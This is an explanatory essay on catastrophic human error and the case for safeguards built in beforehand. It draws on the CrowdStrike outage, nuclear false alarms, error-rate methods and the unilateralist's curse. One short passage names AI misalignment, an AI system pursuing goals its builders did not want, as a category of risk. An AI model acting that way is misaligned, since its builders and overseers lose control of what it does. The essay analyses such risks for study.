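# Fatal human mistakes at planetary scale and the case for built-in safeguards

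## What the argument claims

For most of history, one person's mistake did only local harm, such as the loss of a house or a ship. Today a technician, official or engineer may work with a pathogen, a nuclear weapon, a chemical plant or a piece of software whose failure would harm far more people. Many writers on catastrophic risk conclude that such technology needs built-in safeguards that still work when the people in charge are wrong. They add that these safeguards must be installed beforehand, since the worst mistakes may leave nobody to install them afterwards. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Project Syndicate's *Risking It All*, wrote of scenarios so devastating that "even one occurrence would be too many".

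### The five premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Technology extends the reach of a single error, where reach means the largest harm that one error can cause before someone stops it.
2. People and organisations go on making errors.
3. Some errors at the largest scale allow no second attempt.
4. Safeguards that do not rely on the operator can lower the chance of the harm or its size.
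5. The reduction is achievable and worth its cost.

Therefore such safeguards should be built in before the error occurs.

A mistake's reach is how much it affects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how a missing hyphen in guidance code destroyed Mariner 1, a spacecraft bound for Venus and worth 80 million dollars. That mistake affected only the spacecraft, but an equally small one in code that runs on a hundred million machines could affect all of them.

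The premise about second attempts explains the word "before" in the conclusion. Engineers ordinarily learn from accidents. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. But as Grey and Segerie point out, humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and put better safeguards in place afterwards. Without that premise, the argument would still support safeguards, but a society could reasonably wait for the first disaster to find out which ones it needed.

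The remedy has two premises of its own because a reader can accept the whole account of the danger and still think that the safeguards do not work or that their burdens outweigh their benefits. These premises also contain the main value judgement, in the words "worth its cost". A person can accept the conclusion without thinking catastrophe likely or wanting technology to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI disasters might unfold, argues that a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation requires both a mechanism capable of effects that large and safeguards that fail to prevent or contain them, and the argument from error concerns the second condition.

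### Mistake, malice, mechanical fault and coordination failure

A mistake is an act or decision that causes harm the person responsible did not intend and would have avoided with correct knowledge or execution. An operator who copies 0.13 as 0.31 fails in execution, while a ship's crew that follows a plan it wrongly believes will keep it clear of a cyclone fails in knowledge. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, calls failures of execution "slips" and "lapses" and uses "mistake" only for the faulty plan. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the words in the same way. In this argument, "mistake" must cover both kinds of failure, because a wrong digit can do as much damage as a wrong plan.

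Malice differs from a mistake in that the person wants the harm. NOPSEMA defines human error as the failure of a planned action to achieve a desired outcome, so a saboteur who causes the damage he wanted has not made an error. Breaking a rule on purpose is not in itself malice. HSE observes that people who break safety rules usually mean well and want to get the job done. When such a shortcut has consequences the person did not expect, NOPSEMA counts it as human error, and it is also a mistake in the wider sense.

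Nuclear regulators make this distinction in their terminology. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*, "security" deals with theft, sabotage and other malicious acts, while "safety" covers accidents, and the measures for the two often differ. The glossary defines an accident as any unintended event whose consequences matter for safety, including operating errors and equipment failures. Of these, only operating errors are mistakes. A purely mechanical fault is an equipment failure that no one caused by a faulty act or decision, as when sound relays burn out at the rate their maker stated. If an engineer made the safety of a whole plant depend on one such relay, its burn-out is a mechanical fault, but any resulting accident is not purely mechanical, because the engineer's decision was a mistake.

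A coordination failure is a bad outcome that each party foresees and would avoid if all could bind themselves, but that each has reason to risk when acting alone. It can happen even when nobody lacks information or skill. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call a risk structural when it comes from incentives and surroundings. Their test is to imagine that one agent had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might well have prevented an accident, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow moving.

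In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a related test to technologies with a hidden risk. He counts a resulting disaster as inadvertent only if the key actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination, wrongly believing that the technology would do more good than harm.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a vaccine plant stores killed virus for the vaccine and live virus for research in the same cold room, in vials whose labels differ by one letter.

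A tired technician misreads the one letter that distinguishes live vials from killed ones, and sends live vials to the filling line. This is a mistake because she wanted a safe vaccine and would have had one if she had read the label correctly. If a clerk had typed the wrong letter, the technician would have read the label correctly and the mistake would be the clerk's. If a worn print head had dropped the letter, the immediate cause would be a mechanical fault, and the possible mistake would be the decision to rely on a single letter.

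A saboteur who swaps the labels on purpose sends the same vials to the same line, and causes patients the same harm, as a technician who swaps them by mistake. But the saboteur made no error in knowledge or execution, so better training would only make him more effective. Testing every filled batch for live virus would stop the shipment in either case, provided that the saboteur cannot tamper with the test. Caps of different colours would help the technician a good deal but hardly hinder the saboteur. Evidence that a measure prevents mistakes therefore does not by itself show that it prevents malice.

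Much of Bostrom's paper concerns malice. In his "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials, and a few people want to use one. The remedy he examines is real-time surveillance of everyone. The five premises don't directly support that remedy because they are about error.

In the last case, two companies are each about to sell such a vaccine. Both know that the batch test takes six weeks and that skipping it endangers patients, but both skip it because each fears that the other will do so and take the market. Neither has misread the situation, and a warning about the dangers would tell them nothing new. If only one restored the test, its rival's untested vaccine would arrive first and still reach most of the patients. This is a coordination failure, and both companies would gladly sign a rule that bound them both. Grey and Segerie describe the same pattern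 among AI developers, who can all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions hardly change.

Some real events are hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. They did not intend a death, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the decision among several "dangerous trade-offs with safety" that the engineers made. One commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse.

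Whether such a case counts as a mistake depends on what people believed. Engineers who underrated the danger made a mistake, but those who judged it correctly, and went ahead only because their rivals would, took part in a coordination failure. Other people judge the danger correctly, are free to stop, and carry on. Grey and Segerie call this indifference, and their examples include tobacco companies that learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. Indifference fits none of the four categories, and the argument from error does not cover it.

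Calling something a mistake does not settle who is to blame. Rohin Shah, replying under the same post, notes that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as accidents but still blame Boeing for them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a similar division for AI, naming four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its builders did not want, has no counterpart in the vaccine plant. It can still count as a mistake by the builders if they did not intend the harm and would have built something else had they known better.

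### How large is "planetary"?

Planetary-scale harm is harm that affects a large share of humanity or the conditions humanity depends on. "Large" is vague, and two published thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Bostrom sets his threshold at "civilisational devastation", which he defines as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. With a little over eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths, a share he notes is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster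 is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government. Something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust would be bad enough even if many people survived.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use a much lower threshold. They asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 AI risks on a five-point scale. The top point, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than one million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, as well as intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation. One million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000. One hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and a single hurricane can do that much damage while killing at most a few thousand people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level of their scale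 may not be equally bad.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 shows how far apart the two thresholds are, though it serves here only as a measure of size, since nobody has shown that a mistake caused it. Grey and Segerie put its toll at 50 to 100 million deaths, which is fifty to a hundred times the survey's threshold. The world then had about 1.8 billion people, so the pandemic killed between 3 and 6 per cent of them, well below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. It also fell short of his economic threshold, a 50 per cent fall in world GDP, which he says would be larger than any drop in recorded history. A probability of "catastrophe" in the survey's sense therefore cannot be used as a probability of devastation in Bostrom's sense.

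A mistake is fatal if the affected society cannot recover from it, so that nobody can apply the lesson. Size alone does not make a mistake fatal, so neither threshold marks the point where recovery becomes impossible. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. The extreme case is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, and Bostrom treats it under a separate version of his hypothesis. The premise that some errors allow no second attempt is about fatal mistakes, so an example that merely passes one of the two thresholds does not establish it.

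### External safeguards

An external safeguard is a mechanism that prevents or limits harm without relying on the judgement of the person or body whose error it guards against. The clearest example is an automatic trip, which shuts a process down when a reading leaves its safe range. NOPSEMA lists automatic trips, alarms and secondary checking among the ways to limit the effects of error. An alarm only partly qualifies as an external safeguard, because it detects the problem by itself but leaves the response to the operator. HSE warns companies against assuming that an operator will always be present, notice the problem and act at once. Training, however good, does not qualify because it works through the judgement of the person who may err.

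The safeguard can also be a person or an office. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives examples from older fields, including the supervisor who oversees a bank's balance sheet and the pharmacist who checks a physician's prescription before the patient receives the drug. Whether a safeguard is external depends on whose error is in question. The pharmacist is an external check on the physician, but someone else has to catch the pharmacist's own errors. The emergency brake in the Uber car could have corrected a failure of the driving software, but it didn't protect against errors by the engineers, who were able to turn it off. One response is to use several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent the harm. The IAEA calls this defence in depth.

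### Tractability and the two objections behind the word

Tractability is how much a risk falls for a given amount of added effort. Suppose the vaccine plant's batch test costs 5 million dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disastrous shipment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. The chance falls by 7.5 in 10,000, or 1.5 in 10,000 for each million dollars. Whether the test is worth buying also depends on the size of the disaster. If the shipment would kill 10,000 people, the test saves 7.5 lives a year on average.

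People who call planetary risks intractable may have either of two complaints in mind. One is that the risks are hard to estimate. The figures for the vaccine plant are invented, and there is no record from which to take real figures for a disaster that has never happened. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. If nobody knows the probability of a disaster before or after an effort to reduce it, nobody can show that the effort lowered it or compare the effort with other uses of the money.

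The other objection is that even if someone knew the chance exactly, no measure that people would adopt, pay for and enforce in practice would reduce it by much.

Either complaint can be right while the other is wrong. Astronomers could calculate the path of a very large asteroid to the kilometre and have no way to deflect it. A plant manager may not know how often live virus reaches the filling line, and still have good reason to think that testing for it will keep some of it from patients. The two complaints can also reinforce each other over the life of a technology. Grey and Segerie explain the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still shape a new technology while they know little about its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in society that controlling it is difficult and costly.

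Both complaints count against the fifth premise. Doubts about estimation apply to "worth its cost", because no one can weigh a benefit of unknown size, and doubts about practical means apply to "achievable". A critic who thinks safeguards do nothing at all must also reject the fourth premise.

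## How technology extends the reach of one error

John von Neumann, a mathematician whose computing machine had helped to build the hydrogen bomb, was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote *Can we survive technology?* (1955) for the business magazine Fortune. The essay contains an early version of the first premise, in an argument about speed.

The industrial revolution brought more energy, easier control over large undertakings and faster communications, which together sped up trade, manufacturing, migration and war. Von Neumann argued that companies, armies and governments mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time rather than to finish sooner, because people still needed about as long to react, decide and change their habits.

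The area a traveller can reach in a given time grows faster than his speed, until it covers the planet. In a week, a courier who rides 100 kilometres a day can reach any place within 700 kilometres. If he travels ten times as fast, he can reach any place within 7,000 kilometres, an area nearly a hundred times as large. If his speed then triples, he can reach the whole planet, because no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. After that, travelling faster does not increase the area he can reach.

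Von Neumann thought in 1955 that the world had reached this limit or soon would. Further acceleration would then shorten the time available to respond. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a conflict before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He recalled a First World War remark that the admiral commanding the battle fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon".

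How far an error reaches depends on how fast its effects spread and how long people take to stop them. In von Neumann's account, the effects spread faster and faster, while people still take about as long to notice and respond.

### Why von Neumann did not blame error

Von Neumann attributed the crisis to technology's relation to geography and political organisation, and wrote that it "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". New techniques had effects that spanned the Earth, while each government controlled only a small part of it. Earlier generations had been able to spread over more territory and merge into larger political units, and he regarded this room to expand as a safety factor that was running out. On this view, even statesmen who never made a mistake would be in danger. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a structural risk.

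He also thought a ban on dangerous techniques would fail, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate and because only a world authority could enforce it. He expected any search for "automatically safe channels" for progress to end in frustration. The remaining safeguard, in his view, was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

None of this refutes the first premise, which concerns how much harm an error can do, not what causes the wider crisis. If anything, the loss of room helps explain why errors now matter more. When a ruler's disastrous choice affected only his own country, people elsewhere could carry on and even send help, but if the effects cover the Earth, nobody is left unaffected to help. Von Neumann's dissent is still a reason to doubt that preventing mistakes would be enough, since rival states could cause a disaster they had all foreseen.

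Von Neumann's remedy is harder to reconcile with the rest of his essay. If survival takes 1,000 correct decisions in a row, and leaders have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each one right, their chance of getting them all right is about 37 per cent (0.999^1,000). Most real decisions are more forgiving because people can correct a bad one, but von Neumann himself said the time for correction was shrinking. His remark about safe channels concerned progress as a whole, and he did not discuss devices such as an automatic trip, which protects one plant against a few known kinds of error.

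Some of his forecasts look wrong now. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a large scale by then. The argument from fixed reaction times doesn't depend on either forecast.

### How small acts add up

Most of the dangers in von Neumann's essay are sudden, but he noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Countless people burned that fuel to heat a house or run a factory, and none of them chose to warm the world.

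In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1980) built an ethical argument on the observation that people act for immediate, ordinary purposes, which he called "proximate ends", while technology carries the effects of their acts across the world and far into the future. These effects accumulate, so each person acts in a world that earlier acts have already changed, and past experience becomes a poor guide. The accumulation may eventually destroy what made the acts possible.

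When a thousand farmers pump water from the same underground reservoir, no single well lowers the water noticeably. But after thirty years, their combined pumping has lowered it so far that a farmer who does what his father did gets a dry well, and if the reservoir collapses, nobody can pump at all.

As long as the farmers believe that rain refills the reservoir, they are making a shared mistake. Once they know it is emptying, but each keeps pumping because the neighbours would otherwise take the water, they have a coordination failure. Since 1955, carbon dioxide emissions have become much less of a mistake and much more of a coordination failure. Jonas expected periods of ignorance to be common, because the ability to predict effects lags behind the power to cause them. He also proposed a rule for deciding under uncertainty, but his account of accumulation does not depend on it.

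Damage that accumulates from many people's acts is only loosely an example of one error's reach, because no single act causes it. It is a better example when those acts all follow from one design decision, as with the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

### Concentrated energy and self-copying agents

Besides accumulation, an error's reach grows through concentrated energy, agents that copy themselves, identical systems installed everywhere, and a rise in the number of people able to act. A safeguard against one of these four may do nothing about the others.

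Concentrated energy is the easiest example to understand of how technology extends the reach of one error. The complete fission of one kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much energy as 18,000 tonnes of TNT. A worker who mishandles a stick of dynamite endangers the people nearby, while a mistake that sets off a nuclear weapon can destroy a city. But because the location and size of an energy store are known, engineers can calculate the largest explosion in advance and keep people at a distance, although fire and fallout may spread beyond the blast.

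The harm from a virus or a self-copying program is not limited by the amount that escapes. If each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of infection brings about a million new cases. If each infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person dies out after about ten cases. Whether an accident stays local or becomes global can therefore depend on a modest difference in how easily the agent spreads, which the person who released it may have misjudged.

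The Internet Worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, disabled up to 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then connected, according to Muffett's figures in the short blog post *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*. Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, released it on purpose but did not mean to cripple machines. He had programmed it to check whether a machine already held a copy, but to stay one time in seven even if it did. That was far too often, and the copies piled up until the machines stopped working.

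### Identical systems: the CrowdStrike update

When many organisations install the same system, one error can affect them all without passing from one to another, because every copy contains the same fault or receives the same bad instruction. The clearest recent case is the failure of 19 July 2024.

The American company CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. On Windows computers, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the rest of the machine. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike sends its customers small files of detection rules, 10 to 12 times a day according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Before the failure, the company rigorously tested changes to its program code and released them in phases, but it sent the rule files to all customers at once.

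CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a new type of rule that the company introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. This did no harm for almost five months because every rule of the new type had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never looked for the missing input. The company's tests also used wildcards there, so they did not reveal the mismatch.

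On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input. An automatic checker approved the rule because the checker was also designed to expect 21 inputs from the software. Falcon then looked for the missing input, read past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Seventy-eight minutes is fast for an organisation whose people have to notice a problem, find its source and agree on what to do. The case closely fits von Neumann's account because the file spread at the speed of the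 network but could not be withdrawn until people acted.

Those 8.5 million devices were less than one per cent of all Windows machines, whereas the worm disabled a far larger share of the internet in 1988. The disruption was wide because many of Falcon's customers run critical services. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that airlines and banks had trouble, emergency telephone lines failed in several American states, and a German university hospital cancelled some non-urgent operations. Mac and Linux computers kept working because the faulty file went only to Windows machines.

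Recovery took much longer than 78 minutes. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but a crashed machine would often restart, load the bad file and crash again before it could download a correction. Someone then had to start it in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart it. Technicians could not do this remotely because the restricted mode had no network connection. Dark Reading's *Companies struggle to recover from CrowdStrike crippling Falcon update* gives an average of 15 minutes per machine, which would come to more than two million hours for 8.5 million machines. The true total was lower because some machines recovered on their own after a few restarts, according to Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage*.

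Encryption slowed recovery from the CrowdStrike outage. Each machine with an encrypted disk needed its own long recovery key, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations could not readily access their keys because of the outage itself.

Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled 5,000 flights, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. The article puts the cost to affected companies at 5.4 billion dollars and reports that 97 per cent of the affected devices were thought to be working again by 24 July. CrowdStrike's figure of about 99 per cent by 29 July is less informative because it compares all Windows machines running Falcon, including those that never crashed, with the number online before the update.

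The failure was neither planetary nor fatal. Its estimated cost was about a twentieth of the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, and everyone involved could apply the lesson afterwards. Within eight days CrowdStrike had added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of its list, and another that compares the number of inputs when engineers build the software. It also began to send each new rule to a small group of machines first and check for signs of trouble before sending it to larger groups. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by the following summer Falcon could detect repeated crashes and recover without human help, and customers could decide when to accept new rules.

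In November 2024, Microsoft announced a plan requiring security companies to release every update gradually and watch for ill effects (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's *What's next* reports that, two years later, the company made a platform generally available that lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel, where a crash is less likely to bring down the machine. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that suppliers will not all leave the kernel at once, and that a security program outside it can still freeze or apply a wrong rule.

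The changes have security drawbacks. Releasing a rule in stages leaves the last customers unprotected against a new attack for longer. Experts who spoke to CIO Dive before the platform's release warned that security software outside the kernel may be too slow to stop a short-lived malicious program and is easier for attackers to tamper with. CrowdStrike still maintains that kernel access is critical.

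Not everyone learned the lesson. In November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, made a small change that made a configuration file larger than expected. The file spread across its network and caused crashes that disrupted the web for millions of people, as Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports.

### Expected loss

A short formula shows why it matters whether one bad file reaches a few thousand machines or several million. If people perform an act N times, each act goes wrong with probability p, and each error causes a loss L, then

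expected loss = N × p × L.

The result is an average over many repetitions, and the loss in any one year may be far above or below it.

CrowdStrike releases 10 to 12 rule updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that receives it, and that the company first tries each update on 8,500 machines and stops the release if they crash. The expected number of crashed machines is then 4,000 × 1/10,000 × 8,500, or 3,400 a year.

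Now suppose the company sends every update to 8.5 million machines at once, a thousandfold rise in L, while its engineers become careful enough to make half as many errors. The expected loss is then 4,000 × 1/20,000 × 8.5 million, or 1.7 million machines a year, which is 500 times as large as before.

To get back to 3,400 machines a year through care alone, the engineers would have to cut their error rate to one update in 10 million. At 4,000 updates a year, that means one bad update every 2,500 years, and no company could release enough updates to confirm that rate. Trying each update on a small group of machines first is much easier, because it lowers L and doesn't require anyone's judgement to improve.

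The formula gives the same result for a thousand separate crashes as for one event in which a thousand machines crash together, although a technician who can repair thirty machines a day could easily handle the crashes if they were spread over a year. It also assigns each error a fixed loss, which is wrong for accumulating harm, where the damage from one more well depends on how many wells there already are.

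### More people able to act

N can grow because the same people act more often, as when a company issues more updates, or because more people become able to act. In 1955 von Neumann wrote of two nuclear superpowers, with Britain building its own weapons. Nine states now have nuclear weapons.

When any one actor can make a decision that affects everyone, it is easy to underestimate how much adding actors raises the chance that one of them will act on a mistaken judgment. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, which resembles the climate control that von Neumann expected, each of twenty advanced nations can cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that the risks are too great, but the twentieth concludes that the benefits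 are greater and goes ahead, which affects all twenty.

Suppose an act is harmful, and each of twenty nations, judging independently, has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is good. Each then has a 95 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 64 per cent. That chance would be 5 per cent with one nation and 92 per cent with fifty.

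No nation in the example is reckless, and each is right 19 times out of 20, but the decision falls to whichever nation makes the largest error in favour of acting. Better judgement lowers the risk, but adding more nations can cancel the gain. If each nation's chance of error falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of the twenty acts falls from 64 to about 40 per cent. If the number of nations then doubles, that chance returns to 64 per cent.

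These figures hold only if the nations err independently. Governments that read the same studies and talk to one another will tend to make the same errors, and if all twenty always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be only 5 per cent. As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that an actor who sees that all the others have held back should treat this as evidence that it may be wrong, and lean towards what the group would decide together.

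Having many independent actors can also be a benefit. Suppose an act is good, and each actor has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. A single decision-maker would miss the opportunity half the time, but twenty would all miss it only about once in a million. The curse is therefore an argument against independent judgement only where a single actor can impose a harm on everyone and the others cannot undo it.

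### Technology also protects

A critic may reply that the technologies that spread errors also carry warnings, medicines and repairs, and that Falcon exists to stop attacks that could do great damage. If protection has grown faster than danger, the world may be safer even though a single error can reach further.

The long-run record of natural disasters supports much of this reply. *Natural Disasters*, a data page by Ritchie, Rosado and Roser (2022) at Our World in Data, reports that disasters such as floods, droughts, storms and earthquakes killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and about 45,000 a year in the 2010s. The world's population almost quadrupled in between, so the risk per person fell about fortyfold. Better forecasts, stronger buildings and faster food relief helped, as did the wealth to pay for them.

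These figures are good evidence that technology can greatly reduce the harm from known hazards, and they weaken any claim that it makes life more dangerous on the whole. But they provide little evidence about the first premise, partly because they cover natural events and leave out most human mistakes, and partly because the average loss can fall while the largest possible loss rises.

Technology can reduce the average number of deaths while making the worst disaster far larger. In a hypothetical world, 1,000 separate towns each have a 1 per cent chance every year of a flood that kills 1,000 people. About ten towns flood in a typical year, so the average toll is 10,000 deaths. Engineers then end the floods with a single system that protects every town, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that kills five million people. The average toll falls by half, to 5,000 deaths a year,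 but the worst plausible toll rises from perhaps 20,000 or 30,000 deaths in a bad year to five million in a single day.

People in the protected world would find it hard to see from their records that the largest possible loss had grown. If the system has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of running for fifty years without failing is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95 per cent. The records would therefore most likely show half a century with no deaths, just as they would if the system were perfectly safe. Anyone who thought the largest possible loss had grown would have to argue from how the system was built.

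The real averages have a similar weakness, because a few enormous events dominate them. In the database behind the figures, a single drought in China in 1928 accounts for about three million deaths, more than half the total for the 1920s. Records also can't include kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet. In July 1945, a statistician working from past deaths would have estimated the yearly toll from nuclear explosions at zero.

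## How people err when the stakes are high

The second premise is that people keep making mistakes even where a mistake could do great harm. If they did not, the longer reach of their mistakes would matter little. Trained staff who knew what was at stake have made mistakes in missile warning centres, in pathogen laboratories and, in 2026, at AI companies.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The British psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), classified errors by the stage at which they occur. In a slip, a person has the right plan but does something else, as when a pharmacist reaches for one bottle and picks up the one beside it. In a lapse, the person forgets part of the plan, as when a mechanic answers the telephone halfway through a job and then leaves out a step. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. The argument from error uses "mistake"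 more broadly, to include slips and lapses.

Authorities disagree about how to classify lapses. Reason put them between planning and action, when a person has to hold the plan in memory, while British and Australian regulators group them with slips as failures of execution. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places them with mistakes at the planning stage. The regulators' grouping is more useful for choosing a remedy. A checklist reminds a mechanic of a step he forgot, but it will not help if the checklist itself is wrong.

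Reason also distinguished two kinds of mistake. In the first, a person applies a familiar rule to a situation it does not fit, as when a doctor treats a rare infection as flu because nearly every patient with those symptoms has flu. In the second, no rule fits and the person has to work from an incomplete understanding, as physicists did when they underestimated the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test.

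People tend to notice their slips and lapses sooner than their mistakes. A pharmacist who picks up the wrong bottle may see the label a moment later and realize it's the wrong one. But a doctor who carries out a wrong plan sees each step go as expected, so has little reason to stop. Someone else, or the patient's condition, usually has to reveal the mistake. This difference matters in high-stakes work because experience makes mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate slips, which happen when a skilled person performs familiar actions with little attention.

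Many errors also happen long before the accident. Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. People at the controls commit active failures, which take effect at once. Latent conditions, such as a poor design or a postponed repair, can remain in a system for years. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs was a latent condition that did no harm for almost five months. Xiao and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because people can look for latent conditions in advance, but nobody can predict exactly when an operator will make a slip.

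### Putting a probability on an error

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how often operators will err as well as how often pumps will fail. Human reliability analysis provides estimates of operator error. In one of the oldest methods, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each step in a set of tables, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the tables in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

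The handbook puts the chance of misreading a number on a dial at 3 in 1,000. Its "error factor" of 3 means that the true value probably lies between a third of that figure and three times it, or from 1 to 9 in 1,000. An operator who reads fifty dials then has about a 14 per cent chance of misreading at least one (1 − 0.997^50), though given the uncertainty it could be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent. For a skilled person who feels in danger, the handbook multiplies the error rate in step-by-step work by five, which raises the chance of at least one misreading in fifty to 53 per cent.

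Time matters even more when the crew has to work out what is wrong. The handbook gives a control-room crew a 1 in 10 chance of failing to diagnose an unusual event within ten minutes, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within thirty. The error factor here is 10, so the chance of failure after thirty minutes could be as high as 1 in 100 or as low as 1 in 10,000. HEART, a British method that J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, gives an even higher chance of error, 0.55 with a range of 0.35 to 0.97, for a wholly unfamiliar task that someone performs at speed without understanding the likely consequences. An officer who faces what looks like a real missile attack for the first time nearly fits that description, although training and drills make the task more familiar.

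These error rates are only rough estimates. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested three methods, including THERP and HEART, by asking thirty British practitioners to estimate error rates for thirty tasks whose true rates the researchers already knew. About 72 per cent of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate. With estimates this rough, a designer can tell that one task is far riskier than another, but can't certify that a plant's operators will cause a disaster only once in a million years. Xiao and colleagues still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main weaknesses.

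The second premise requires much less precision. It would hold whether people misread a dial once in every 1,000 readings or once in every 10,000, as long as they read enough dials.

A more popular statistic gives weaker support. Xiao and colleagues report that human failure accounts for 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. This is a share of accidents, so it could be just as high in an industry that had one accident a century. It also depends on how far back the investigator traces the causes. If a driver misses a bend with no warning sign, one investigator may blame the driver and another the road authority. Xiao and colleagues caution that the label "human error" tends to hide the conditions that led to the error.

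### Four false alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the US bomber command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from an exercise, which people had run on equipment connected to the live warning system. Accounts differ on whether someone loaded a tape into the wrong machine or a software test went wrong. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate site.

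On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks beforehand, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews. They saw a fast object rising off the Norwegian coast on a path that resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for ordering a strike, for the first time. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that the alert was as serious as Yeltsin made it sound.

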